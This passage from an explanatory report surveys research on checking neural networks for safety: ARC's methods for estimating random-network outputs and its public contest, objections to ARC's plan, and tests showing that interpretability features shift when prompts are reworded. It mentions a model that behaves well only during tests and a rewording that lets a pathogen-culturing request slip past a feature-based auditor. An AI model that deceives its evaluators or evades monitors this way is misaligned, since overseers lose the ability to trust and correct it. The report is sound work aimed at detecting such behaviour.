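ARC's main result so far concerns untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of a ReLU network with random weights on normally distributed inputs.

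The method passes a description of the whole distribution through the network. If the value entering a ReLU has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, which can be calculated without running the network. After several layers, the values are correlated and no longer exactly normal, so the method also tracks cumulants. The first two cumulants are the mean and variance, and later ones describe finer details of the distribution's shape.

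For a fixed number of layers of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves that ARC's best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. The result holds on average over random weights and as the width goes to infinity. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities as low as 1/(100N) to within 30% with about as much computation as N samples would take, even though N samples would usually contain no such event.

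ARC lists several limits of the method. It often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimized it for real hardware. The computation it needs also grows faster with depth than sampling's does, and matching sampling is still an open problem when depth grows in proportion to width. Most importantly, training can create the kinds of fine detail that the method leaves out.

ARC and AIcrowd are running a public contest on the problem of random networks, with a $100,000 prize pool. AIcrowd says ARC's published methods "break down as the depth grows". The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The second uses 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closes on October 17, 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

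Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and some of the published entries favor it:

- *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a first-phase entry whose developers spent most of their effort on analyzing the weights and concluded that this had been a mistake. Their improved form of sampling had 2.2 times less error than the contest's own sampling reference for the same computation.
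- skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, chosen without looking at the weights. The score was 4.2 times better than the reference.
- *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that gives a weight of 75% to an estimate from the weights and 25% to one from sampling. The combination reduced the baseline score by about 25%.

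The published entries may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions a contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a published description. The published entries do show that ordinary sampling can be improved. A method based on the weights has to beat the improved versions too, and it is unclear whether any does on deep networks.

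### Objections to ARC's plan

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and whose posts ARC recommends. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that some of a network's behavior can't be explained by anything inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of who was elected president in 2008. An explanation of GPT-2 has to accept that the two words go together as a brute fact about its training data.

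But if explanations may contain brute facts, there must be a rule for which ones to allow. If "the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to" were acceptable, the explanation would not reveal that a model behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi also worries about wasted effort. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity causes both. A program that searches for deeper explanations could use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the deception.

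In 2026, a researcher who has since returned to ARC replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that ARC now intends to explain everything the network computes and to accept unexplained facts only about the outside world, preferring simple ones. A fact such as "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of the model, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search for simple facts should reject it. Because the explanation would describe the structure of the whole network, it would no longer have to prioritize certain questions. The estimator would instead spend more time on questions that required more precise answers.

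This plan is clearer and easier to prove wrong than the one Matolcsi criticized. It is also more demanding, because ARC can no longer dismiss a difficult pattern as a brute fact. AlgZoo is a fair test of the plan because its networks do pure calculation on inputs with a known distribution, but ARC has not yet passed that test at 432 parameters.

For real data, Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples while still reasoning about the network only from its weights. He argues that training has optimized the network to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized the outside world that way. This argument becomes less convincing as other AI systems write more of what a model reads. Winer says ARC has spent little time on the problem. He also says ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding structure in a network and passing it to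 an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director makes the best case for continuing the research. When a simple computational experiment gives a surprising result, mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found a reason eventually. Neural networks are computations too, so their behavior should also have reasons, even if no person could read them. The riskier assumption is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it through training. The director gives this assumption less than even odds and puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Matolcsi's estimate is lower.

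Success would still not produce guarantees of the kind Katz and colleagues proved. An estimate that catastrophes happen once in 10¹⁸ uses could be far more informative than a vacuous bound, but only if the guesses behind it are correct. The evidence for those guesses comes mainly from random networks, which have not been trained and so have not learned to deceive.

### Proofs about small components

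Another response is to verify only the parts of a system that are small enough. The published results support this response more than any other. Proofs over whole input spaces exist for control networks with a few inputs, where people can state what the network must do and current verifiers need only minutes. A designer could have a large, unverified model make suggestions and a small, verified component make the final decision.

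This works if the small component can detect a bad suggestion. For an aircraft, a few distances and speeds may be enough to do that. Checking a written answer would mean interpreting the text, which seems to require another language model.

One can also try to verify a language model piece by piece. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) begins with the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret language models. Like the crosscoders in the last section, these networks represent a model's internal values as a short list of active features, each with a readable label. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the values at one layer, and a transcoder reproduces an MLP layer's output from its input. A safety auditor might read the features to decide whether to block a request.

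Ladner and Althoff tested whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They listed the 20 strongest features before and after the rewording, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Identical lists score 1, and lists with half their features in common score 0.33. The table gives averages over layers.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | Synonyms for all main words | Rewritten by a language model |
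|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
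| Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In one example, the original sentence activated features about growing a pathogen in a culture. After a small change in wording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

The replacement networks explain only part of the changes. GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym, so some of its internal values probably changed for good reason. To separate the two effects, Ladner and Althoff measured how closely a replacement follows the model. They used a verifier to prove an upper limit on the difference between the outputs of an MLP layer and its transcoder, much as Hadad and colleagues did with circuits. For an autoencoder, they compared the input with its reconstruction.

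The proofs cover a continuous region around the internal values that reworded sentences produce, so they apply to infinitely many points. For GPT-2's first layer, Ladner and Althoff proved that the autoencoder's error is typically below 1, about as much as rewording a sentence changes the model's own values. The proven error limits rise in later layers, and so do the largest errors found by direct search. This shows that the autoencoders are less accurate there and that the verifier isn't just overestimating the error.

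Training can help, as it did for image classifiers. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 to make its errors easier to bound, the proved limit on those errors fell by about 90%. The retrained version also used 81% fewer features, an average of 13.9 at a time. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that no allowed change would remove them from the top 20.

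These proofs cover original parts of a language model, and the same method also worked on replacement networks for Llama 3.2 1B. But each proof starts in the middle of the model, from a region that Ladner and Althoff constructed around sampled values. They have not proved that every rewording produces values in that region.

One proposal for closing this gap is to verify each block separately and then link the results. If a value leaving the first block is always between −2 and 2, but the proof for the second block covers only values between −1 and 1, the two proofs don't connect. One could compute a tighter range for the first block, prove the second for a wider range, or retrain either. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the region covered by the current proof is about five times too small. Enlarging it loosens the limits for that block and may cause the same problem in the next one, much as errors accumulated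 in the compact proofs.

Even a complete chain would prove only that the features closely match the model's internal values. Ladner and Althoff point out that an accurate replacement network can still lack a feature for a particular danger. The auditor would then see nothing unusual. For VerticalCAS, a separate proof about how aircraft move connected the advisories to the absence of collisions. Nobody has an equivalent proof connecting a language model's features to the effects of what it writes.
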